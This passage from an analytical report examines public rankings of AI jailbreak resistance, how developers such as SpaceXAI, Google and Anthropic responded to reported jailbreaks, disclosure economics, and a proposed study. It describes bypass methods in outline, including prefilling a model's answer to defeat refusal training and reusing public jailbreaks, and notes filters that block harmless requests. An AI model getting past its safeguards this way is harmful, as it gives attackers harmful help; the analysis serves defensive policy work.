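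Repeating the measurement also matters. The medical centre discovered its second compromised account only after the next month's ranking. The second facial-analysis audit used the same photographs as the first, so outsiders could check the companies' announcements. A live jailbreak ranking has this advantage over a one-off report, provided its publisher keeps the test stable enough for a developer's scores to be comparable over time.

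### Improving the score without the security

A company that cares about its place on a list can improve its score instead of its security. Tang and colleagues saw some organisations try to get their names off SpamRankings.net. Anyone could remove their provider's mail server from one of the two sources behind the site, but the published rankings relied mostly on the other.

Even a real drop in spam doesn't show that a company's computers are secure. The company could block outgoing messages from infected computers without cleaning them, and criminals could still use those computers to steal data or attack other sites. Tang and colleagues acknowledged that organisations might fix their spam and ignore everything else. The results of the Asian experiment were similar, with some evidence of less spam but no overall fall in phishing sites.

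A company can also report a better result by choosing a favourable way to count. When IBM ran its own version of the facial-analysis test, it reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17%. IBM counted only the answers in which its system was at least 99% confident, whereas Raji and Buolamwini counted every answer. IBM's method isn't necessarily dishonest, since a customer could also ignore uncertain answers, but a reader who saw only the lower figure would think the problem was nearly solved.

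Hospitals can improve their scores by changing whom they treat. *Hospital quality reporting and improvement in quality of care* notes evidence that public reporting leads some to avoid severely ill patients. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* says that the death rate after bypass surgery in New York State fell from 4.17% to 2.45% between 1989 and 1992, after the state began publishing results. Turning away the riskiest patients could account for some of that fall, because although the rates are adjusted for how ill the patients were, no adjustment captures everything a surgeon can see.

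An AI developer can do the equivalent by refusing whole subjects, if the list tests only harmful requests. It could also train a filter to recognise the publisher's known attacks. Suppose those attacks succeed 60% of the time before an update and 5% afterwards, while the success rate of attacks the publisher has kept secret falls only from 60% to 50%. Judging by the public score, the developer would seem to have nearly solved the problem, but an attacker with a new jailbreak would succeed almost as often as before.

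## How AI developers have acted after their models were shown to be breakable

A filter that recognises only a publisher's known attacks is a narrow fix. Developers can make broader fixes, but these tend to take longer or block harmless requests more often.

### What counts as a fix

Developers mainly respond to a jailbreak in four ways. The times below are rough.

| Response | Time needed | What it stops | Effect on legitimate users |
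|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking one prompt | Hours or days | That wording and close copies | Almost none |
| Retraining a filter | Days or weeks | Attacks similar to the training examples | The filter blocks more harmless requests |
| Retraining the model | Usually months, with the next release | Potentially many kinds of attack | The model may refuse more, depending on the training |
| Closing accounts | Minutes, once the developer notices misuse | One user, until they open another account | Some innocent users lose access |

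An attacker can often get around a blocked prompt by rewording it, so retraining a filter stops more attacks than blocking individual prompts. The developer collects a few examples of an attack, has an AI model write many variations, and trains the filter to recognise them all. Peng and colleagues tested this in *Rapid Response* (2024). After seeing one example of each type of attack, their best filter cut the success rate of those types by a factor of more than 240, and that of related attacks it hadn't seen by a factor of more than 15. Those results came from a benchmark, where nobody was trying to find a way past the new filter.

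A stricter filter also blocks more harmless requests. Suppose a service handles 10 million requests a day, 100 of them harmful. Retraining its filter raises the share of harmful requests it blocks from 90% to 99%, and the share of harmless ones from 0.1% to 0.5%. The filter now misses one harmful request a day instead of ten, but blocks about 50,000 harmless ones instead of 10,000.

Anthropic deliberately accepted many wrongly blocked requests when it released Claude Fable 5. It sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups, from clearly harmful ones, such as writing ransomware, to ordinary work, such as debugging. The filter is meant to block the two most dangerous groups, but it also blocks some ordinary work and many requests in the third group, such as looking for software flaws that other models can find too. Anthropic calls this extra blocking a safety margin, because a jailbreak that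 gets slightly past the filter should then produce only help that Anthropic considers low-risk.

Anthropic's biology filters were also broad. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that when he asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented, the system passed his question to a less capable model because it was about biology. Anthropic reworked these filters in August 2026, which cut such switches by about 85% in its own tests (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). A developer can therefore start with a broad filter and narrow it later. The 85% figure doesn't show whether the narrower filter misses more harmful requests.

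Retraining the model takes longer, and the best-defended models also have several other layers of defence. Timm and colleagues noted that the strongest safeguards they tested appeared to have taken more than a year of repeated improvement. Anthropic deployed its new filters with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI deployed layered defences with ChatGPT Agent that July. A developer with weak safeguards might therefore block a publicised attack within weeks but need about a year to catch up with the leaders.

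Closing accounts achieves little when users can cheaply open new ones. Gleave suggested requiring a minimum deposit, which would make it expensive to keep opening accounts but wouldn't require users to prove who they are.

### Where a fix can reach

When a developer updates the filter on a hosted model, the change applies to every user's next request, and users don't have to install a patch. The developer can also switch the model off while repairing it.

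None of this protects an open-weight model that someone has already downloaded. The only safeguard left on the copy is the model's refusal training, and someone who controls the copy can often defeat it. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, complied with only 0.3% of direct harmful requests. When they began its answer for it, using the same short text each time, it complied with up to 99.4%. A language model continues the text it is given, so an answer that begins helpfully tends to continue that way.

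Open weights don't explain every unfixed jailbreak, though. FAR.AI reported in *Security Stress Test* (May 2026) that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Attackers with little skill succeeded 98% to 100% of the time, depending on the type of harm. The jailbreak also worked through an API, where the company running the service could have filtered it, and DeepSeek could have trained the new model against it before release.

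### Reports that got little response

Public jailbreaks kept working for a long time on hosted models too. In *"Do Anything Now"* (2024), Shen and colleagues collected jailbreak prompts from online communities and found five that succeeded 95% of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The oldest had been online for more than 240 days.

The next year, researchers at Ben-Gurion University found that leading chatbots were still vulnerable to jailbreaks discovered months earlier, as Landymore reported in *It's Still Ludicrously Easy to Jailbreak the Strongest AI Models*. The researchers had contacted the companies before publishing their paper, *Dark LLMs* (2025), and said the replies were often inadequate. Some companies didn't answer, and others said that jailbreaks fell outside their bug-bounty programmes.

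SpaceXAI, which makes Grok and was then called xAI, responded even less to a serious private report. Its bug-bounty programme excludes problems with the model's behaviour and directs people to an email address instead. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper wrote to that address about a universal jailbreak, including screenshots of several very harmful answers and redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on making a chemical weapon. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, he received only an automated reply.

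SpaceXAI may have strengthened Grok's safeguards even though it sent no personal reply. One universal jailbreak worked reliably on Grok 4 in the autumn of 2025, but Grok models resisted it much better in tests the following year. A new biology-risk flag often appeared in the visible parts of their reasoning just before a refusal. SpaceXAI may have acted on someone's report, or it may have been improving the safeguards anyway. People who report a jailbreak can't tell which unless the developer explains what it changed.

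Google also excludes jailbreaks from its disclosure programme. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, its stated reason is that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and it said users should report harmful answers through its products. When the two tried this, they found a thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe", which gives no confirmation that anyone has received the report, and a form for reporting unlawful content, on which Google warns that it may take no action. Neither lets a researcher describe how the jailbreak works.

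Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute Google's reason for turning jailbreak reports away, because developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a fix. Adding a filter may take days or weeks, while making a model recognise harmful requests however they are disguised can take much longer. But the time a permanent repair takes is a weak reason to turn reports away, since they would supply training examples for a filter that could reduce the danger in the meantime.

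Developers also disagree about what is urgent. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that one developer had responded to what FAR.AI considered a severe universal jailbreak by saying it was "not on our roadmap". Another treated the same kind of result as a top priority. FAR.AI has personal contacts at many of these companies and tests models for some of them, so an unknown researcher would probably find it harder to get attention.

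Some developers may prefer not to have a detailed report. Legal scholars have warned that documenting a model's risks could help someone sue the developer for negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that this legal risk discourages companies from acknowledging reports, but they don't show that it influenced SpaceXAI or Google.

OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports of jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but researchers have to apply to join these programmes and sign confidentiality agreements. Anthropic's confidentiality terms cover even jailbreaks it has fixed, unless it agrees to publication. This secrecy keeps working attacks private but prevents outsiders from learning how quickly the company fixed them. The known cases may therefore make developers look slower than they are, because researchers who received no useful reply are free to complain,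 while participants in a successful programme may have to stay quiet.

### Private testing that preceded better safeguards

The largest improvement with a published measurement came without a public ranking. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute broke one model in about 10 minutes but needed more than seven hours to break another released six months later. Davies, who described the results in December 2025, said his team had used a known public attack on the first model.

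Developers seem to have achieved this through deliberate work on safeguards. In a competition the institute ran with Gray Swan, a model's score on a science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. Davies instead credited separate filters and extra training. He also said his team had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to find, report and fix several attacks.

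This is good evidence that a developer can make its hosted model much harder to break within months, but weaker evidence that private reports caused the change. Davies didn't name the two models or say whether they came from the same company, so the second developer may have invested more from the start. The institute's testers still broke both models. They had also become better at attacking over their two years of this work, so the difference in how long the models took to break may understate how much stronger the second model's safeguards were.

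Safeguards at some companies were already getting much stronger before FAR.AI published its list, so part of any later improvement would probably have happened anyway.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards for a small group of trusted partners. The US government learned of a jailbreak that month, and on 12 June it ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Stan (2026), in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, described this as apparently the first time Washington had forced a commercial AI product offline.

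The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was minor. It wrote that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. It described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. Anthropic said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak and that every developer's safeguards were vulnerable to narrower ones. It argued that if governments withdrew models over narrower jailbreaks, developers would essentially have to stop releasing new models. Anthropic supported giving the government power to block unsafe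 releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

Later tests supported part of that argument. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. All eight models the company tested, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same exploit. The answers in Amazon's report therefore gave an attacker little that wasn't available elsewhere.

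These comparisons are less informative about what the technique might have found in other code. Anthropic concluded that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work, but the company had an obvious interest in that conclusion. Its first statement also didn't mention the exploit code. Officials who had seen someone get past the safeguards within days of the launch had some reason to wonder what else might get past them.

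Despite its objections, Anthropic trained a new filter on the behaviour in Amazon's report and found that it blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. When the filter blocks a request, the system notifies the user and passes the request to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic acknowledged that the new filter also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often. The government lifted its order on 30 June, 18 days after issuing it, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

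Fable 5 had been available for three days when Anthropic suspended it, before the new filter was in place. The public could therefore use the jailbreak for only those three days, apart from the small share of attempts that still get past the filter. Withdrawing a hosted model can stop misuse before a fix exists, but it also cuts off every legitimate user.

Outside tests provide only limited evidence about the repair. Anthropic wrote that government researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in the week of 13 July and found no universal jailbreak, but it hadn't tested the June version. It also looked only for universal jailbreaks, and Amazon's technique was narrow, so FAR.AI's result can't confirm that Anthropic closed this gap.

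Anthropic also launched a programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5 on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, and began setting up a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. It started working with other companies on a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider the HackerOne programme unusually open. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, tell other developers about it, and publish it after agreeing a date with Anthropic.

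When Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote about the programme in August, Anthropic's channel for chemical and biological jailbreaks was still confidential. They attribute this difference from cybersecurity, where the government had intervened, to outside pressure. The timing fits their explanation, though Anthropic may also consider biological details more dangerous to publish. If they are right, developers improve most where they face outside pressure.

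The case shows that a developer can build and deploy a targeted filter in under three weeks when it has a strong reason to, but a ranking might not give it one. Anthropic had lost access to all the customers of its two newest models, while a company that comes last in a ranking can keep selling. Anthropic had also doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before launch. A company with fewer specialists might need much longer under the same pressure.

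A public claim that didn't involve the government got a different response. That June, a well-known jailbreaker who calls himself Pliny the Liberator posted what he said was a bypass of Fable 5. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reported that Anthropic denied the posts proved a real jailbreak. The evidence was disputed, so Anthropic may have been right not to treat it as urgent. Still, a developer can dispute a test more easily when it faces only publicity than when it faces an order to stop selling the model.

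### Whether a ranking has caused a fix

The best-documented responses differ mainly in what the developer stood to lose by waiting.

| Weakness | Who raised it | Cost to the developer of waiting | Response | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreak in Grok, October 2025 | A researcher, by private email | Little, while nobody else knew | An automated reply | Grok resisted at least one jailbreak from that autumn better in 2026 |
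| Old jailbreak in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, May 2026 | FAR.AI, in a public post | Bad publicity | None known | The jailbreak had already survived one change of model |
| Narrow jailbreak in Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | The US government, after a report by Amazon researchers | Customers for its two newest models | A new filter within 18 days | The filter blocked over 99% of attempts in Anthropic's tests |

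None of these cases involved a ranking. FAR.AI's comparison of two versions of Grok doesn't fill that gap, because the newer version's results were mixed. An expert found ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 or more. The random search also found more of them overall for Grok 4.5.

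But the ranking can't have caused the improvement in biology. Timm and colleagues tested Grok 4.3 in the week of 29 June and Grok 4.5 in the week of 13 July, and SpaceXAI had released both versions before FAR.AI published the ranking on 29 July.

A developer has other reasons to start with biology. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that companies' voluntary commitments had focused on it and that harmful biology requests are easier to separate from legitimate ones. Requests about chemical weapons are harder to separate because international agreements name the weapons publicly and the dangerous knowledge is about manufacturing, which has many ordinary uses. The change in Grok therefore suggests that SpaceXAI could strengthen its safeguards when it chose to, and that it hadn't yet done so in other areas.

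The companies' first replies to the ranking didn't promise specific repairs. Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told a journalist that the results weren't a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety, because some jailbreaks are more severe than others. He added that Google was constantly improving its safeguards. Anthropic's spokesman attributed the company's good result to its sustained investment. OpenAI and SpaceXAI didn't comment.

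Shah's point about severity is reasonable, since FAR.AI didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct, but it doesn't explain why the same attacks failed against Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI also sent developers an unredacted report before publishing, so Google had more detail about the weakness than the public did. If Google later fixed these jailbreaks, it would be hard to tell whether the private report or the public ranking had prompted the fix.

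Naming the weak model doesn't seem to have made developers' replies more specific. In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, released the results of covert tests from that spring. Gliha and Freeman reported in *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* (2026) that investigators got past the safeguards of four major AI platforms. Each platform produced a feasible attack plan in under 12 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). GAO named the four platforms but presented their individual results under the letters A to D. Company officials generally said they would keep improving safety, and Shah said something similar about a ranking that identified Gemini.

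Developers' later scores are more useful evidence than their statements. Grok 4.5 came last in F5 Labs' August ranking, but by November Grok 4.7 was third, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. This is the strongest sign so far that a developer near the bottom improved after the rankings appeared.

Grok's improvement is still weak evidence that the rankings prompted it. SpaceXAI had been strengthening Grok's safeguards before July, and it may already have planned the changes in Grok 4.7 by then. F5 Labs' scores can also change when a model hasn't, as happened with the open-weight Qwen3.5. A change in the test would have to favour Grok over Claude to explain the new order, so some of Grok's improvement is probably real. But it shows only that Grok 4.7 resists F5's attacks, which differ from the ones FAR.AI used.

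There is less sign of a change at Google. In tests published after FAR.AI's ranking, a different universal jailbreak got Gemini 3.1 Pro to answer 26 of 29 harmful cybersecurity requests with its reasoning turned off, though some of those tests may have been run before the ranking came out. Gray Swan has since tested the model's successor, Gemini 4 Neon, but it measured the chance of a break in one attempt instead of counting universal jailbreaks, so the result can't show whether Google's safeguards improved. On that measure, Gemini 4 Neon was about four times as likely to break as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on chemical weapons and about twice as likely on biological ones. So nearly four months after FAR.AI reported a similar gap, Google's newest model was still easier to break than OpenAI's.

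## Calculating and testing whether a ranking does more good than harm

A publisher can calculate how much faster developers would have to fix vulnerabilities to offset a given rise in attacks, and then look for ways to measure both. It can't tell from developers' later scores whether publishing the ranking helped.

### The break-even point

The expected harm from a weak model is:

harm = successful attacks per day × days until the fix × harm per attack

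Suppose publication multiplies the number of attacks per day by a and the number of days until a fix by f. If the harm per attack stays the same, publication multiplies the total harm by a × f, so it helps when a × f is below 1. The days should be counted from the publication date, since publication can't undo earlier misuse. The inputs in the examples below are illustrative, not estimates.

Suppose a developer would fix a weakness in 90 days on its own schedule, but fixes it in 30 after a ranking names its model. Then f is 1/3, so the number of attacks per day could triple before the gain was lost.

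If the developer does nothing, f is 1 and any extra attacks are a net loss, so a 20% rise in attacks means 20% more harm. Publicity doesn't always get a response, as the unfixed DeepSeek jailbreak in *Security Stress Test* shows. For open-weight copies that people have already downloaded, f is 1 whatever the developer does.

A publisher usually can't tell in advance which developers will respond to a ranking. If half of them would cut their fix time from 90 days to 30 and the rest would do nothing, the average would fall to 60 days, and attacks could rise by 50% before publication did net harm. If only a quarter would respond, attacks could rise by only 20%.

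These limits are too generous if attacks are concentrated soon after publication. Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* cites a finding that the total number of attacks on a software flaw grows roughly with the square root of the time since disclosure. On that curve, √(30/90) = 58% of the attacks expected in 90 days happen in the first 30. A fix on day 30 then prevents only 42% of them, so publication does more harm than good if it multiplies the 90-day total by more than 1.7, rather than 3.

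An imperfect fix also lowers the limit on how much attacks can increase before the ranking does more harm than good. If the fix on day 30 stops 90% of attacks, the remaining 60 days still bring as many attacks as 6 unprotected days. The developer has in effect cut 90 unprotected days to 36, so the limit is 2.5 times the original rate of attacks.

Publication could also change the average harm per attack. If it doubles the number of attacks but each new attack does half as much harm as an existing one, harm per day rises by 50%, not 100%. The calculation also covers only one weakness. A developer that expects to appear in the next ranking might strengthen its next model before release, and the repair time for the current model wouldn't reflect that benefit.

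### When attackers move between models

Attackers may respond to a ranking by switching models, so a calculation for one model can be badly wrong about the total. Suppose attackers misuse two equally vulnerable models 10 times a day each, and without a ranking both would stay vulnerable for 90 days, which makes 1,800 cases of misuse. A ranking then names one of them, and most of the other model's attackers switch to it, so the named model is misused 18 times a day and the other twice. The named model's developer fixes it on day 30, and all the attackers move to the other model. If that model stays vulnerable until day 90, the total is still 1,800 cases.

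Publication leaves the total for the two models at 1,800 cases, or 20 a day for 90 days. It looks like a success if we count only the named model, whose cases fall from 900 to 540. The total would fall to 1,200 if half the attackers gave up when the named model stopped working, and to 600 if the ranking got both models fixed by day 30.

Attackers can also move from a strong model to a weak one. Suppose 100 people want harmful help, and an attempt succeeds 10% of the time on the strong model and 80% of the time on the weak one. Without a ranking, half start with each model. If everyone gives up after one failure, 45 succeed. A ranking that sends them all to the weak model raises that number to 80. But if everyone who fails on one model tries the other, 82 succeed with or without the ranking. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* predicts that most attackers will be this persistent, in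 which case a ranking mainly saves them time.

### What the published models assume

Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, started from two slogans that seem to contradict each other. Computer security experts say there is no security through obscurity, while a Second World War slogan warned that loose lips sink ships. Swire's answer was a grid based on how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. In the terms used above, the grid looks like this:

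| | Defenders gain little (f near 1) | Defenders gain a lot (f well below 1) |
|---|---|---|
| **Attackers gain little (a near 1)** | Public domain: disclosure changes little | Open source: disclosure helps |
| **Attackers gain a lot (a well above 1)** | Military: secrecy is better | Information sharing: it depends on which effect is larger |

How much attackers gain depends partly on how often they can try. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001) uses the example of a pit covered with leaves, which may catch the first trespasser, but the next one knows to walk around it. Most software is like the pit after the first attack, because attackers can probe it repeatedly and tell each other what they learn. Secrecy works better if the defender keeps filling in old pits and digging new ones, or uses a hidden camera, which an attacker can walk past without noticing.

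Aitel (2004) objected on the Full Disclosure mailing list that attackers can run any program as many times as they need. Swire replied that they can't always do so when the program runs on someone else's system. A hosted model runs on someone else's system, and its developer can watch for attacks and change the filters between attempts. But repeated attempts are still practical. FAR.AI sent several hundred thousand prompts in its tests of four models. Keeping the details of a filter secret may therefore protect a hosted model for a while, but an attacker can learn from a few attempts that the model is weak.

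The grid is hard to fill in with numbers. When Shostack (2004) reviewed the paper on a blog, Swire agreed that it is often hard to estimate how much attackers learn from an attack. They also discussed whether attackers need the best information or only enough to get in, and Swire conceded that there is less reason for secrecy in the second case. That applies to rankings, because someone seeking harmful help needs only a model that is weak enough, not the weakest one.

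Swire concluded that disclosure helps defenders more when there are many outside users, nobody can warn only the friendly ones, and no authority can make them act. Only the last condition clearly fits a hosted model. A ranking's publisher can privately warn the one company able to fix the model, but can't make it do so. Most of the added benefit of publicly naming the model, compared with reporting privately, therefore has to come from pressure on the developer.

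Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, modelled how the threat of disclosure puts pressure on software vendors. In their model, a public body decides how long a vendor has before a flaw becomes public, and the vendor decides when to release a patch. Left alone, the vendor usually patches later than is best for society, so the public body shortens the deadline.

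A developer might be slow to fix a weak model because it bears only part of the cost of misuse. In an invented example, suppose misuse costs society $9,000 a day, of which the developer bears $1,000. Fixing the model in T days costs the developer $8.1 million / T, so a faster fix costs more. The developer's total cost, 1,000 × T + 8,100,000 / T, is lowest at 90 days, while society's, 9,000 × T + 8,100,000 / T, is lowest at 30 days. If a ranking costs the developer another $8,000 a day in lost sales until the model is fixed, the developer will choose 30 days.

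The total cost to society then falls from $900,000 to $540,000, assuming competitors gain the lost sales. Misuse could rise 2.3-fold before publication did net harm. The limit is below 3 because the faster fix costs an extra $180,000.

The deadline model fits hosted models well in one respect, since jailbreaks mostly harm people with no connection to the developer. But it assumes that a vendor can patch a flaw before it becomes public. A developer that first learns of a weakness when the ranking appears can't do that, although it may still hurry to improve its result in the ranking's next update.

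Rescorla was much more sceptical of disclosure. In his model, a researcher has found a flaw that nobody else knows about. Disclosing it brings a fix, but also attacks on the many users who are slow to install the fix. Staying quiet costs nothing unless an attacker finds the same flaw. Disclosure reduces the expected cost of attacks only if:

p × (C₁ + C₂) > C₂

Let p be the chance that an attacker rediscovers the flaw, C₁ the harm from attacks while only a few people know about it, and C₂ the harm from attacks after it becomes public. If C₁ is 25 and C₂ is 100, p has to be above 80% for publishing the flaw to do more good than harm.

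Rescorla estimated p from records of software flaws found between 1997 and 2002. If researchers were using up the supply of flaws, they should have found fewer in a given program as it aged. Even the most favourable reading of the data implied that half the flaws would remain after about two and a half years, and the data were also consistent with no decline. With such a large supply, an attacker was unlikely to find any particular flaw soon. On a mailing list, a critic objected that other people were often likely to find the same bugs he did. Rescorla (2004) replied that this was an open question and hadn't been studied enough.

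An attacker is much more likely to rediscover a jailbreak for a badly defended AI model than a particular software flaw, because any one of the model's jailbreaks will do. FAR.AI's random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 among 1,000 attacks. Someone who tried 50 of those attacks at random would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one that works. Secrecy therefore protects such a model much less than it protects software with a single flaw.

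But Rescorla's argument about supply also applies to fixes. If the developer blocked 30 of the 63 jailbreaks, someone trying 50 attacks would still have about an 81% chance of finding one that works. A ranking may hardly shorten the time a model stays vulnerable unless it gets developers to block whole classes of attack rather than just individual prompts.

The other main harm in Rescorla's model, attacks on users who haven't installed a patch, disappears when a developer fixes a hosted model for everyone. Publishing after the fix is therefore much safer than it was for the software Rescorla studied, but a ranking that names a model earlier still exposes it until the fix. Rescorla also noted that finding flaws might be worthwhile if vendors could fix them without disclosing them, which a hosted model's developer can do.

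A ranking is supposed to work mainly by embarrassing vendors. Rescorla left this effect out because there was no good evidence at the time that embarrassment made vendors improve. Later studies found that disclosure did speed up patches, so the omission is harder to justify now.

*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, a more recent paper, presents a model in which disclosure can be the best policy only when attackers can search for unknown flaws cheaply. By that reasoning, naming an AI model that costs $58 to break helps attackers less than revealing a weakness that would have cost thousands of dollars to find. However, the paper assumes that vendors disclose flaws by releasing updates and that users decide whether to install them, a choice that users of a hosted AI model don't face.

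Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned AI researchers not to assume that what works for software flaws would work for their own publications. Vendors can often patch software within weeks and send the fix to users automatically. Misuse of AI often exploits ordinary social habits, which are harder to change. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. People recognise each other by voice, and no software update can change that. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant share of cases.

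That conclusion doesn't apply directly to jailbreak rankings. Shevlane and Dafoe were discussing research that could give attackers new abilities, whereas a ranking reports a weakness in a company's product. By their criteria, the case for disclosure is stronger when someone can apply a fix centrally, as with a website, and the developer of a hosted model can do that. The case is weaker when the flaw is part of the system's basic design. Language models fall somewhere in between, because developers can block known classes of attack but testers keep finding new ones.

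Open-weight models are closer to the locks in another of their examples, a 2003 paper that showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. No fix was both cheap and complete, and owners would have had to replace their locks one building at a time.

Shevlane and Dafoe also pointed out that a publication most helps people who are skilled enough to use the information but not to discover it. For a ranking, these are people who can find or adapt a jailbreak but don't know which model to try. This group may be fairly small, since anyone who can find or adapt a jailbreak can usually test it on a few models. Shevlane and Dafoe also rejected the excuse that someone else would publish anyway, and advised asking which decision the whole field should make. When several rankings already exist, one more may add little to the attack rate, but the practice as a whole could still be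 harmful.

### A study that could settle the question

None of these models can supply the values of a and f for jailbreak rankings. A group of publishers could estimate them with an experiment:

1. Test each developer's hosted models with two similar sets of attacks. Share one set with the developer and keep the other secret.
2. Send every developer an equally detailed private report on the same day.
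3. Draw lots to decide when to publish each developer's name and results, for example after 30, 60 or 90 days.
4. Re-test every two weeks with the secret attacks, and with harmless requests to catch developers that simply refuse more.
5. Compare repair times and misuse reports between developers already named and those still waiting.

All the developers would have the same private information, so a consistent difference in repair times should come from the publicity. The secret attacks would show whether a developer had fixed the weakness or only blocked the examples it received. Choosing at random which companies to name first would prevent the publisher from picking those it expected to respond.

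Developers still waiting would know their turn was coming and might hurry too. The study would then underestimate the effect of publicity, because it would compare actual publicity with the threat of it. Promising some developers permanent secrecy would solve that problem, but the public would never learn about their weak models.

A bigger problem is the small number of developers. With eight, there are 70 ways to choose which four to name early, so the chance that all four would fix their models before any of the others by luck is 1 in 70, or 1.4%. With four developers, there are only 6 ways to choose two, so the chance of an equally perfect result by luck is 17%. FAR.AI's study covered four developers and found universal jailbreaks in the models of only two.

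Splitting the results by domain would help. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each had universal jailbreaks in four domains. For each model, a publisher could disclose two of those domains, chosen at random, and delay disclosing the other two. That gives 36 possible combinations, so a perfect result would have a 2.8% chance of occurring by luck. But a developer might respond to bad publicity about chemistry by strengthening its cyber safeguards as well, which would hide the effect.

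Models also change quickly. Gray Swan's reports on three Gemini 4 models are all dated between 10 and 18 November 2026. A developer may replace a vulnerable model before fixing it, while customers keep using the old version. The study should therefore track developers instead of individual models, and count a weakness as fixed only when every version the developer still offers resists the secret attacks.

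The attack rate would be harder to measure than repair times, because developers hold most of the data on misuse and define it differently. A developer might also look harder for misuse after bad publicity, so its reports could rise even if attacks didn't. An outside auditor could reduce this problem by applying one definition to random samples of conversations from before and after publication, while protecting users' privacy.

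The most serious cases may be too rare to compare. If a developer normally had ten a year, it would expect 2.5 in three months. A doubling to five would be weak evidence of a real increase, because chance alone would produce five or more about 11% of the time. The study would probably have to count attempts or blocked requests instead, which may not rise in step with serious harm.

Attackers who switch models would distort the comparison further. Suppose naming one model draws five misuse cases a day from another that is still waiting to be named. The named model rises from 10 cases a day to 15, and the other falls from 10 to 5. Comparing them suggests that publicity added 10 cases a day, but the total hasn't changed. The study would need to add up misuse across all the models and compare periods when new names are published with periods when none are. Other rankings would also have to cooperate,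 or they might name a developer during its waiting period.

Withholding names raises an ethical problem because, for several weeks, a business or government might choose a model that the publisher knew was weak. Naming a model early could also put people at risk, and the people affected in either case would not have agreed to take part. The best defence of the study is that nobody yet knows which choice does more harm, and that every developer could start work on a fix immediately.

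The publishers could agree to end a delay if they learned that attackers were using the weakness. Ending it whenever a developer did nothing would harm the study more, because those cases show whether publicity makes a difference. A less demanding version would randomize only the order in which publishers test models, since they can't test them all at once anyway.

### What trackers could record now

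Publishers don't have to wait for an experiment to start collecting useful data.

| What to record | What it would help to estimate |
|---|---|
| Dates of the private report, the developer's reply, the fix and publication | Whether fixes come sooner after publication |
| Results from a secret set of attacks that stays the same between updates | Whether a better score reflects stronger safeguards |
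| Refusals of harmless requests | Whether the developer simply blocked more |
| Mentions of each model on jailbreak forums before and after an update | Whether attackers' interest changed |
| Dates when other people publish attacks that the tracker had kept secret | How long secrecy protects a model |

Some of what this testing needs already exists. Gray Swan dates its model reports, keeps its test items private and publishes a log of changes. In its contests, people attack models without knowing their names, so they can't put extra effort into a model because of its reputation. FAR.AI withheld some attacks and could use them for repeated tests.

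Those unpublished attacks could also help answer the question Rescorla left open. He proposed taking a known group of flaws and measuring how quickly other people found them. A tracker's operators could do the same by recording when an attack they had kept secret appeared in a forum or contest.

Before each update, a publisher could also ask developers which safeguard changes they have already scheduled, and keep a dated record of the answers. Otherwise the publisher might later credit the ranking with a fix that was coming anyway.

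## Deciding what to publish, when, and whom to tell first

Before testing anything, a publisher has to decide whether to name the models, how much to reveal about the attacks, how long to wait before publishing, how to grade the results and whom to tell first. It should announce these rules before it has results, because every developer that does badly will have a reason to ask for an exception, and some may be the publisher's customers.

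### Whether to name the models

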